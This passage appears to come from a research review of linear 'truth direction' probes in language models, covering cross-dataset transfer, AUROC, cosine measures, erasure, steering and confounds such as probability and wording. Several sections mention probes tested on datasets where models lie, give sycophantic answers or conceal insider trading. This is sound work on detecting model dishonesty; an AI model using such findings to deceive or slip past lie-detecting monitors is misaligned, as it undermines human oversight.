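Four of the five sets have about 1,200 claims each, which Gemini-3-Pro wrote and the researchers filtered by hand. The fifth, on ethics, has 4,000 items from an existing benchmark. The researchers made some claims false by inserting a negation and others by changing a quantity or substituting a fact, so the word "not" was a poor guide to the label. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe fitted to any one kind of claim worked well on the other four. For example, a probe fitted to definitional claims had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims.

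This goes well beyond cities and translations, but all the claims are short, and all except the ethical ones appear as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact."

Directions transfer less consistently between question-answering benchmarks. Armstrong and colleagues computed a difference of means from fifty ARC questions, then used it to choose answers on other benchmarks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the option to which the model assigns the highest probability.

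| Test | Qwen, 1.5B | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU, chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU, world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

A direction found on science questions helps with the history questions in MMLU, a collection of exams, but does little for TruthfulQA. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most natural continuation of a passage. The baseline measures something close to this, so a direction can score far below it without being reversed. For Gemma and Llama, even directions fitted to HellaSwag scored below the baseline.

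How well a direction transfers depends on the dataset it was trained on as well as the distance between tasks. TruthfulQA is a common source but seems to be a poor one. Statements about cities, animals and chemical elements did better. Bao and colleagues' statement-trained probes had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. The MMLU probes were probably poor estimates, because they were trained in 4,096 dimensions on only about 4,000 items spread over 57 subjects.

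### Failed thresholds and failed directions

Low accuracy on a new task can come from a badly placed threshold, whereas a low AUROC means that the direction itself has failed.

Suppose a direction still separates true from false with $d' = 3$, but all the scores have shifted by $s$ standard deviations relative to the threshold. With equal numbers of true and false items, the accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}+s\right)+\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}-s\right)\right]$$

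Accuracy drops from 93% with no shift to 75% with a shift of 1.5 and 53% with a shift of 3, while the AUROC stays at 0.98.

Shifts of this kind are likely because activations differ more between tasks than between right and wrong answers. Azizian and colleagues mapped the activations in two dimensions and found that most tasks formed separate clusters, with right and wrong answers mixed together inside them. They read the clusters as support for task-specific geometries, but the same direction could still separate right from wrong answers inside each cluster, because the distance between clusters affects only where the threshold should be.

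Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with the threshold fixed at zero. Their logistic probe trained only on TruthfulQA was right 82% of the time on that dataset but 54% on eight others, and the accuracy of the difference of means fell from 77% to 51%. These drops could be due to a bad direction or a bad threshold. Cho and colleagues tested other models and datasets using AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Their TruthfulQA probes had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, so the direction itself failed in those tests.

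The information was still present, since new probes fitted to each of those datasets had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.96, depending on the model and dataset. On a fourth dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while a probe fitted to HaluEval reached 0.99. A score of 0.18 means that something in the direction reverses between the two datasets, as association does under negation.

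Orgad and colleagues counted such reversals as successes because they scored each transfer by the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.18 became 0.82. Even with this advantage, transferred probes rarely beat a baseline computed from the model's output probabilities, which makes the paper's negative conclusion about transfer more convincing.

Centring a test set on its own mean corrects the threshold. Burns and colleagues did this for CCS when they normalised each dataset separately. Centring doesn't change AUROC within a dataset, because it shifts every score by the same amount. Accuracy on centred test sets is therefore comparable with AUROC, but not with accuracy measured using the threshold from the training data.

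Centring requires a batch of examples from the new task, and it works properly only if about half of them are true. If 80% are true, the batch mean lies much closer to the true class. With $d' = 3$, accuracy is then 78%, slightly below the 80% from calling every example true.

A difference in average score between datasets can change the AUROC when a study pools them. If two datasets each have an AUROC of 0.98 but their average scores differ by three standard deviations, the pooled AUROC is about 0.87, because false items from the higher-scoring dataset score as high as true items from the other. Centring each dataset's scores before pooling brings the AUROC back to 0.98.

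### Why a low cosine can go with good transfer

Low cosines are the most quoted evidence for separate directions, but they are weak evidence. If the noise is the same in every direction, a direction at an angle $\varphi$ from the new task's own best direction has the separation

$$d'_{\text{transfer}} = d'_{\text{own}}\cos\varphi$$

When the classes are far apart, a direction that captures only a small fraction of the separation is still useful. With $d'_{\text{own}} = 5$, a cosine of 0.2 gives an AUROC of 0.76 and a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.96.

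Sampling noise also lowers cosines. Armstrong and colleagues report that most of their pairs of directions had cosines below 0.17 in magnitude, with a maximum of 0.31. In the smaller Qwen model, the average vector over fifty ARC questions was 9 times as long as the standard deviation of a typical coordinate. With 1,536 coordinates, sampling noise alone would produce a vector about $\sqrt{1536/50} \approx 5.5$ times as long as that standard deviation. Two estimates from different sets of fifty ARC questions would therefore have a cosine of about 0.6. Noise alone can't explain a cosine of 0.1, but it lowers cosines enough that 1 is the wrong value to compare them with.

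In their own results, a low cosine did not always mean poor transfer. The ARC and MMLU biology directions in that Qwen model had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points. The biology direction itself, estimated from MMLU's small validation set, did not improve accuracy.

Probes with different directions can give the same results, mainly because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data have fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. Two probes can differ widely in the remaining dimensions and still classify every statement the same way.

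For example, suppose two probes have weights $w_A = (1, 3, 0)$ and $w_B = (1, 0, 3)$, which have a cosine of 0.1. If the activation coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 0.001 and 0.001, the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.99, because the large weights multiply coordinates that barely vary.

Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance of the test data, $\Sigma_h$:

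$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma_h\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma_h\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma_h\, w_B}}$$

The Mahalanobis cosine compares a probe direction $w_A$ from one dataset with a probe direction $w_B$ from the dataset used for testing. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. In simulations with five kinds of data, the weighted cosine explained at least 95% of the variance, and the ordinary cosine explained between 1% and 55%. For Azizian and colleagues' probes, the ordinary cosine explained 35% of the variance in how well they transferred.

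The 98% is less of a discovery than it looks. Suppose $w_B$ is the covariance-adjusted direction for the test dataset. Multiplying it by $\Sigma_h$ gives a multiple of $\Delta\mu$, so the numerator is proportional to $w_A \cdot \Delta\mu$, the gap that probe $A$ leaves between true and false items. For equal numbers of true and false items,

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{d'_A}{\sqrt{d'^2_A + 4}} \bigg/ \frac{d'_B}{\sqrt{d'^2_B + 4}}$$

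where $d'_A$ and $d'_B$ are the two probes' separations on the test data. When $d'_B$ is large, the second fraction is close to 1 and the weighted cosine is little more than $d'_A$ on another scale. AUROC is another function of $d'_A$, so the two have to rise and fall together. Computing the measure also requires a probe fitted to labelled test data, at which point a researcher could measure the transfer directly.

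The weighted cosine is still useful for showing that ordinary cosines mislead. The same objection applies to comparing the coordinates of Azizian and colleagues' sparse probes, which use an L1 penalty to set most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared less than 15% of their non-zero coordinates. But an L1 penalty tends to keep one of several correlated coordinates and drop the others, and a small change in the data can alter which one it keeps. Two probes that share no non-zero coordinates could therefore produce similar scores. The objection doesn't apply to the probes' measured losses in AUROC.

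### What joint training can show

One direction can classify many tasks at once even when the tasks share nothing, so its success doesn't show that the model represents truth in one way.

Suppose each of five tasks has its own truth direction, at right angles to the other four, with a separation of $d' = 5$ and noise of variance 1 in every direction. Add the five directions together. On any one task, four of the five components contribute only noise, and the sum has a separation of

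$$d' = \frac{5}{\sqrt{5}} = 2.24, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.24}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.94$$

A researcher who trained on all five tasks together would find one direction with an AUROC of 0.94 on each of them.

The table compares this case with two others. In the partly shared case, each task's difference of means has a common component of length $\sqrt 5$ and a task-specific component of length $\sqrt{20}$, which again gives a separation of 5. In the last case, all five tasks have the same direction. The entries are AUROCs for the difference-of-means estimator.

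| Test | Nothing shared | Partly shared | One direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one task, test on another | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Train on all five, test on each | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Train on four, test on the fifth | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Erase one task's direction, then train and test on another | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Joint training barely distinguishes the three cases. Leaving a task out shows whether anything is shared, and erasure shows whether everything is.

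In the partly shared case, training on $k$ tasks gives a separation of $5/\sqrt{5 + 20/k}$ on a new task. The AUROC rises from 0.76 with one training task to 0.93 with forty, because the components specific to each task average out. More examples from the same tasks wouldn't have this effect.

Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on left-out tasks generally rose as they added training tasks, up to 14 tasks with 41 datasets. This would not have happened if the tasks had nothing in common. Adding more examples from each dataset made little difference, since ten worked about as well as 800.

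Their test is also the most demanding of its kind, because they left whole tasks (summarisation, sentence completion and short factual answers) out of training rather than single datasets. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the difference of means reached 70.5% accuracy and logistic regression 69.2%, compared with 64.8% for asking the model whether the answer was right. In Mistral-7B, the difference of means reached 77.1%. These accuracies depend on a fixed threshold, so they may understate how well the direction itself transfers. The probe combines the outputs of selected attention heads from several layers, so it isn't a single direction in the residual stream.

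Adding the test datasets to the training data raised logistic regression to 79.1% but the difference of means only to 71.6%. Eight more datasets have little influence on an average over 41 others, whereas logistic regression can give extra weight to the examples it gets wrong. The small gain for the difference of means therefore doesn't show that its direction was already universal.

Cho and colleagues left out one dataset at a time. The AUROCs below are averages over SciQ (science exams), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia).

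| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several datasets, without the test set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The AUROCs in the last column are far above chance for every model except GPT-2 Large, so these datasets share something in the newer models. It is less clear how many different tasks share it. A probe tested on SciQ had trained on CommonsenseQA, another set of multiple-choice questions with supplied answers, so the improvement could come from one similar dataset rather than from variety. The GPT-2 models are both smaller than the others and not instruction-tuned, and Cho and colleagues can't tell which difference explains their failure.

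Azizian and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the model's own answers, and performance dropped substantially on every left-out task. A classifier with 16 small networks and a gate that chooses among them did no better than a linear probe. They then used labels from the left-out task to find the best combination of the directions from the other six tasks, but it still did worse than the probe trained on the left-out task.

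That rules out a single direction for all seven tasks, but not partly shared directions, which would also fall short. Their work on thresholds provides evidence that some information did transfer. They used conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from calibration examples to limit the error rate, and aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. On left-out tasks, the probes accepted an average of 56% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. A direction with no information about a task would accept both at the same rate. However, the limit on errors was unreliable, since in a fifth of cases the probes accepted at least 47% of wrong answers.

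One of their arguments for orthogonality doesn't work. A probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the plain sum of the seven separate probes, and they reason that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. But directions that point the same way don't interfere, because their sum points that way too, so we would expect this result whether the directions were orthogonal or aligned.

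The remaining disagreement probably has several causes. Azizian and colleagues scored the model's own answers and included mathematics, while the studies with better results mostly scored text supplied to the model. A direction can also fail on a held-out task because the task is harder, as Poulis and colleagues found with long lists and multi-step sums.

Ying and colleagues' joint probe, trained on all their datasets, did well on every one, but a sum of unrelated directions could explain part of that result. Probes for the five kinds of truth already transfer to one another, so no sum is needed to explain the joint probe's success on those. However, these probes failed on two datasets of lying, one with sycophantic answers and one with an instruction to be dishonest. Three unrelated directions, one for the kinds of truth and one for each lying dataset, would add up to a direction with an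 AUROC of 0.98 on each if every separation were 5. The joint probe therefore shows that one direction can work for all these datasets, but not that the model has a common signal for them.

### Erasing one kind of truth

Erasing a direction can show whether it works across tasks only if the direction is found using labels from one task and the effect is measured on another. Cho and colleagues erased the direction for TruthfulQA and tested on the same dataset, where AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in five models. As they acknowledge, removing one direction is always enough to cause this drop when the label has two values, so the result doesn't show whether the direction works on other tasks.

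Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth at a time with LEACE, a method from Belrose and colleagues that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a label while changing the activations as little as possible. They then fitted new probes to every dataset. Probes for the erased kind did no better than chance, but probes for the other kinds still classified their own kind almost perfectly, so the five kinds can't all depend on one direction.

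The new probes still worked on some datasets but now failed completely on others. Where they failed depended on both the kind of truth erased and the kind used for training. If the kinds shared nothing, erasing one would not change transfer among the others. The pattern fits directions that partly overlap, with different groups of datasets sharing different components. In the model of such overlaps that Ying and colleagues fitted to their results, components shared by three to six datasets had the most signal.

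They also tried to extract the general and specific directions explicitly, with a procedure they call stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection):

1. Fit a logistic probe to all the datasets together, remove its direction from the activations, fit another probe to what is left, and repeat.
2. Do the same for groups of datasets that still share a signal.
3. Fit separate probes to each dataset using what remains.

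The first general direction classified every dataset with an accuracy between 0.85 (logical claims) and 1.00 (a test in which the model conceals insider trading), and the next few were also accurate. After the general directions were removed, most of the remaining directions classified their own dataset accurately but were close to chance on the other datasets.

The specific directions are good evidence that each dataset contains readable information the others lack. The general directions are harder to interpret, because a sum of unrelated directions would also classify every dataset. Finding several general directions in succession doesn't imply that there are several general components either. A logistic probe's weights usually differ in direction from the difference of means, so removing each probe's direction can leave part of that difference, which the next probe can then detect.

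### Steering along general and specific directions

If the general direction were the model's own representation of truth, pushing the model's activations along it should make true answers more likely. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much the push changed the difference between the two answers' log probabilities.

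The 14 specific directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 1.05. The general direction reduced it by 0.07, which multiplies those odds by 0.93. Both effects were larger on questions where the model already gave the right answer a much higher probability (about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one), and minimal where it gave the wrong answer a higher probability. The pushes therefore changed the model's confidence but rarely changed which answer it rated more probable.

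Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. The sycophancy results support this, because the direction specific to sycophantic answers reduced the difference more than the general direction did. The general direction's training data included those answers, so a superposition would inherit part of that reduction.

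Effects this small are weak evidence until they are compared with the effects of random directions of the same length. The directions are also classifier weights, which Sadeghi and Becker found to steer truthfulness less well than the difference of means in most of their tests. A general direction from logistic regression could therefore steer badly whether or not the datasets share an underlying signal. Comparing a difference of means from one dataset with one from all of them, at equal side effects, would help show whether the poor steering comes from using a classifier's direction or from the lack of a shared signal.

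## Is the recovered direction about truth or about something correlated with it?

A direction that works on new subjects may still track a property other than truth, if that property is also correlated with truth in the new data. Candidates include how probable the text is, which words it contains, what most people believe, and whether the model is recalling a stored fact. A direction that tracks one of these should misclassify statements where that property doesn't match truth, so researchers can test for it using such statements.

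### Probable text

True sentences are often more probable than false ones, so a truth probe might only detect probable text. Marks and Tegmark built the `likely` dataset to check this. It contains passages of up to 100 tokens of free text generated by LLaMA-13B, each ending in either the most probable or the 100th most probable next token. Probes trained to distinguish these two endings accurately classified Spanish translations as true or false, but did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those in which probable statements tend to be false.

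The correlations between truth and log probability indicate how a probe that read nothing but probability would perform. Suppose its scores are Gaussian, with the same variance for true and false statements and equal numbers of each. A correlation $r$ between score and truth then corresponds to a separation of

$$d' = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

and a threshold midway between the classes gives an accuracy of $\Phi(d'/2)$. The correlations below are for LLaMA-2-70B.

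| Dataset | Correlation of truth with log probability | Accuracy from probability alone |
|---|---|---|
| `cities` | 0.85 | 95% |
| `neg_cities` | −0.63 | 21% |
| `sp_en_trans` | 0.95 | over 99% |
| `neg_sp_en_trans` | −0.89 | 3% |

Difference-of-means probes fitted to city statements and their negations correctly classified 96% of the negated translations in the 13B model and 99% in the 70B model, which probability alone can't explain.

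This success is better evidence than the failure of the probes trained on `likely`. The surprising token comes last in `likely`, but just before the full stop in a false statement about a city. This mismatch could make a probe trained on `likely` do badly on factual statements even if truth probes did detect probability.

Transfer to affirmative translations is much weaker evidence, because truth and probability almost coincide there. Probes fitted to the two number datasets reach 97% on these translations, but a probe that detected only probable text would too.

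### Wording

A probe could also learn which words go with the label "true". *How High Is 0.6?* tests this by training classifiers on counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences, without access to a language model. It trains each classifier on the same dataset as the published probe, tests it unchanged on the same new dataset, and calls the resulting accuracy the floor.

| Training data | Test data | Words only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
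|---|---|---|---|---|
| `larger_than` and `smaller_than` | `sp_en_trans` | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| `cities` and `neg_cities` | `neg_sp_en_trans` | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| `cities` | `neg_cities` | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| `larger_than` | `smaller_than` | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the words provide no useful information and the probes are almost always right. To express this on a common scale, the study divides the probe's advantage over the floor by the largest advantage possible:

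$$\frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} = 0.94$$

The first row rules out wording but leaves probability as an explanation. The second row rules out both.

The floor of 0.00 in the last row means that the words carry almost complete information about the label, but with the opposite sign. Within `larger_than`, words alone give 99% accuracy, because a linear classifier only has to learn that a large number makes a statement true in first position and false in second. The same rule gives the wrong answer every time in `smaller_than`.

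The formula for the common scale doesn't make sense when the floor is far below chance. With a floor of 0, for example, random guessing would score 0.5, as if it had recovered half of what there was to find. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore drops the formula in such cases and compares the probe with both the floor and chance.

The 13B probe's accuracy of 0.07 is close to zero, as would be expected if the probe detected only the order of the two sizes. The 70B probe's accuracy of 0.55 is close to chance. That probe may combine a feature that reverses between the datasets with one that doesn't, or its threshold may be off. Neither result shows that a truth direction transferred between the datasets, even though the two datasets looked aligned in Marks and Tegmark's plots of the 70B model.

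The 0.35 in the third row has another cause, memorisation. `neg_cities` repeats every city–country pair from `cities` with "not" inserted and the label flipped, so a classifier that memorised a pair gets its negation wrong. If the classifier guessed on the pairs it hadn't memorised, it must have memorised about 30% of all pairs. A linear classifier, which can't memorise pairs as easily, scored 0.47. The 70B probe's 0.37 could come from memorised pairs, from probability, or from the association between city and country that "not" reverses, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

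A more capable text classifier might find cues that word and character counts miss, which would raise these floors. But no classifier trained only on sentences about numbers could learn what a Spanish word means, so the 0.49 in the first row is probably close to correct.

### Whatever is most prominent

A further problem for estimators without labels is that they have to identify truth by some other property. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the conditions CCS imposes don't favour truth, contrary to what Burns and colleagues had assumed.

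Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let the probe assign probability $h$ to the "Yes" version and $1-h$ to the "No" version. The two losses are then

$$\big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 = 0 \qquad \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0$$

The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to each question is $h$.

In a second theorem, Farquhar and colleagues prove that, for any trained probe and any possible set of answers, some probe gives those answers with the same loss as the original, provided the loss is symmetrical. The new probe replaces both probabilities with one minus their value on each question where the answer needs to be reversed. This leaves the consistency loss unchanged, but it can change the original confidence loss, which is 0.04 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 but 0.01 for 0.1 and 0.8. They therefore prove the theorem for a symmetrical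 version of the loss, which they also use in their experiments.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but they may not be linear. On the training questions, a linear probe can often still give the same outputs. If the activations have 4,096 coordinates, some direction will almost always produce any chosen mixture of answers to up to about 2,000 questions. A direction that also works on new questions must use a feature that the activations contain, and the loss doesn't determine which one.

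Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features the unsupervised methods find in practice. They added distractions to the prompts given to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and ran each method from 50 random starting points.

| Prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| A film review, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random at the end | Accuracy on the review's sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means clustering tracked the added word, as did many of the CCS runs. |
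| A film review, with a random opinion attributed to "Alice" | All the methods predicted Alice's opinion and failed on the review. |
| A text to sort by topic, after examples in which Alice gives wrong answers about companies | Almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answers on companies. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right ones. |
| A TruthfulQA question, with an instruction to interpret questions literally | Accuracy rose, mostly for PCA and k-means. |

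In the first result, "banana" appears in both versions of a question, so a linear probe that detected only the word would raise or lower both scores together, which the consistency loss penalises. The probes must therefore have used a combination of the word and the answer label, and the model apparently represents that combination more prominently than the review's sentiment.

The second result can be interpreted in more than one way. The prompt describes Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and it ends with "I think it is", followed by the label. A reader who believed the prompt would expect the label to match Alice's opinion, so the probe may have found the expected answer rather than a representation of what Alice thinks. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that the probe only detects whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match.

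They also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. They infer that the consistency condition has little effect on CCS's answers, since PCA doesn't use it. Some of this agreement would arise anyway if both methods fail on the same hard questions.

Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments. If "Banana" appears equally often in true and false items, it doesn't help a classifier trained with labels tell them apart. The experiments therefore cast doubt on methods that choose a direction without labels, but they don't settle whether a truth direction exists. A classifier trained with labels can still learn a feature that correlates with truth throughout the training set.

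### Common belief

Simple, uncontroversial statements that are true are also commonly believed and easy to verify, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their datasets can't separate these properties. Levinstein and Herrmann add other properties the direction could represent, such as "true or asserted in textbooks".

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better data can rule out only some of these alternatives. Researchers need correct labels, but distinguishing truth from verifiability requires statements that nobody can verify and therefore nobody can label. If some labels repeat a popular mistake, a probe for common belief would score higher than a probe for truth.

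Common belief can be separated from truth using statements that most people get wrong but experts can label reliably, provided the model has also learned the correct answers. Verifiability is harder to separate from truth, because checking a statement's label is itself a way of verifying the statement.

Their argument against unsupervised methods uses a rule of probability. For any property $P$ of a sentence $x$,

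$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

So "true and commonly believed" and its opposite add up to 1, just as "true" and "false" do, and coherence can't tell them apart.

But CCS applies a different test, because it scores a sentence and its negation with the same probe. If a sentence states a fact that hardly anyone knows, a probe for "true and commonly believed" would give 0 to the sentence and 0 to its negation, which is false. The scores would add up to 0 instead of 1, and the consistency loss would take its maximum value of 1. CCS could therefore reject this property if the training data contained enough obscure facts. It couldn't reject "believed by most people" on questions where nearly everyone takes a side, because people who believe a sentence disbelieve its negation.

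The direction that Armstrong and colleagues derived from science questions helped little on TruthfulQA, which includes many popular misconceptions. This could happen if the direction tracked common belief instead of truth, but also if it transferred poorly to other datasets.

Ying and colleagues' probes for definitions and empirical facts also worked on claims about fiction, which can be correct within a novel without describing anything that happened. The probes evidently respond to something broader than literal truth, perhaps whether a claim agrees with what the model has learned about its subject.

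An accurate probe may not show what the model represents as true. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an investor whose uncle's forecasts are always wrong. The investor can make good predictions by reversing the forecasts, but those predictions aren't the uncle's opinions. Similarly, if a model consistently represents a misconception as true, a probe trained on labels could learn to reverse it and classify the claim correctly.

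### Recall of a stored fact

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that probes of a model's own answers mainly detect whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge about the subject. Stored knowledge usually produces right answers, but it can also produce wrong ones. For example, a model that strongly links Barack Obama with Chicago may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago".

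One study tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 incomplete factual sentences and sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the sentence's subject. It measured this dependence by how much the model's predictions changed when attention to the subject's tokens was blocked. An error counted as "associated" if the predictions changed more than they did for the average correct answer, and as "unassociated" otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

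They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each type of error. The AUROCs were:

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
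| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The most informative result is in the last row, where unassociated errors can be detected almost as well from the number of people who look up a subject on Wikipedia as from the activations. These errors mostly concern obscure subjects, so a probe can do well by detecting that the model has little information about the person or place.

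A test that mixes the two types of error would hide the difference in detection between them. Because 84% of LLaMA's errors are unassociated, a single detector with an AUROC of 0.93 on those and 0.69 on the other type would have an overall AUROC of about 0.89.

The score of 0.69 may overstate how well a probe can detect associated errors from the activations. By definition, these errors depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does. A labelled probe could therefore score above chance by measuring only this dependence, without any information about correctness.

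Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that type. After the same training with associated errors, it refused only 33%.

The results are weaker evidence against truth directions learned from statements. The activation is taken at the last token of an unfinished sentence, before the model has written its answer, so the probe is predicting an error rather than classifying a finished claim. If the model has stored Chicago as Obama's birthplace, a probe that tracks what the model represents as true should not detect the mistake. A useful further test would apply a probe trained on statements to the activations from the finished sentence "Barack Obama was born in Chicago."

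The `cities` dataset also guards against this explanation. Each city appears in one true sentence and one false sentence, so a probe that detected only familiar subjects would perform at chance. To do better, a probe needs information about whether the stated country matches the city.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe trained on two labels, true and false, places every sentence on a scale between them, including sentences the model has no information about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* adds a third label, "neither", for sentences with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model can have learned whether these are true. The other statements are about real cities, medicines and word meanings, and include both affirmative and negated forms. The study covers 16 open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

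The study let the two-label probes abstain to give them a fair chance. It used conformal prediction to turn each score into a set of plausible labels, and counted a statement as "neither" unless exactly one label remained. The difference of means, TTPD and a classifier based on PCA still often confidently labelled invented statements true or false. Their training data contained only true and false statements, so training did not determine where a sentence about an unknown city should fall along the direction.

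Probes trained on all three classes did much better, so the activations for invented statements are distinct. This could be because the model represents the lack of an answer, or because it detects unfamiliar names. Earlier work found a direction that separates real from invented entities. Statements about events after a model's training would make a better test, since they can involve familiar names whose connection isn't in the training data. The paper suggests examples of this kind.

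The paper makes a stronger claim, that truth and falsehood are not opposites inside the model. For each class, it fits a direction that separates that class from everything else, then compares the "is true" and "is false" directions. Exact opposites would occupy a single dimension, but the paper reports 1.73 effective dimensions for a support vector machine on the last token and 1.93 for its own method, sAwMIL. On the usual definition of that measure, these figures correspond to cosines of about −0.8 and −0.5 between the two directions.

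But a third class produces this result even when true and false lie at opposite ends of one axis. Suppose the three class means are

$$\text{true } (1, 0) \qquad \text{false } (-1, 0) \qquad \text{neither } (0, \sqrt3)$$

with equal numbers of each and the same noise in every direction. Subtracting the average of the other two means from each class gives

$$w_{\text{true}} = (1.5,\,-0.87) \qquad w_{\text{false}} = (-1.5,\,-0.87)$$

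The two directions point away from each other, with a cosine of −0.5, and both point away from "neither". A probe fitted only to true and false statements would find the first axis, which runs between truth and falsehood.

Another reason to expect a weaker opposition for sAwMIL is that both of its directions have to exclude words such as "the" and "city" as well as statements of the other classes. The two directions therefore share a component unrelated to truth, which raises the cosine between them. The cosines support the idea that invented statements lie off the line between true and false ones, but they don't show that this line is bent or broken.

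The paper also tested whether its directions affect what the model writes. It shifted the activation along each direction just before the ending of a sentence such as "The city of Riga is in" and measured how much more this raised the likelihood of the correct ending than of a random ending of the same length. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL, 0.41 for TTPD and only 0.16 for the difference of means, which had usually been strongest in earlier comparisons. The random ending makes this test easy to pass, because a direction that made any plausible country more likely after "is in" would succeed without favouring the true one.

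### The argument from Tarski's theorem

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues on logical grounds that a complete truth probe is impossible. The argument follows Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain its own truth predicate. The probe mislabels the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE" whichever label it gives. If it labels the sentence true, the sentence misstates its score and is therefore false. If it labels the sentence false, the sentence states its score correctly and is therefore true.

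The reasoning is sound, and it shows that no probe can correctly label every English sentence as true or false. But it doesn't depend on activations, directions or linearity, so a non-linear classifier would also fail on the same sentence. A human fact-checker couldn't correctly label "You will mark this sentence false" either.

Jansma also tested a probe for Qwen3.5-4B, built from 120 labelled sentences. It classified 34 of 36 new sentences correctly, and both errors were in arithmetic. Its scores for sentences about its own output were scattered, but it handled "This sentence is written in English" well, so self-reference alone didn't cause the scatter. The logical argument doesn't depend on these scores, but they do show that sentences about the probe's output are unlike anything in its training data.

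Allowing truth scores between 0 and 1 gives "This sentence is not true" a consistent score. If its score is $v$, its score should also be $1 - v$, so $v = 1/2$. But no score is consistent for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5", because any score below 0.5 makes the sentence true and any other score makes it false.

A probe with a "neither" label can avoid mislabeling the sentence "The probe labels this sentence FALSE" by abstaining. The sentence is then false, because the probe didn't label it FALSE, so the probe has missed a falsehood but hasn't labeled it TRUE. Such a probe can be right whenever it labels a sentence TRUE or FALSE, but it must abstain on some sentences.

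The truth of "The city of Paris is in France" doesn't depend on any probe's output, so the argument gives no reason to expect a probe to misclassify statements like it. Jansma accepts that probes along one direction work surprisingly well in simple cases.

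## What happens to the direction when the model is led to say false things?

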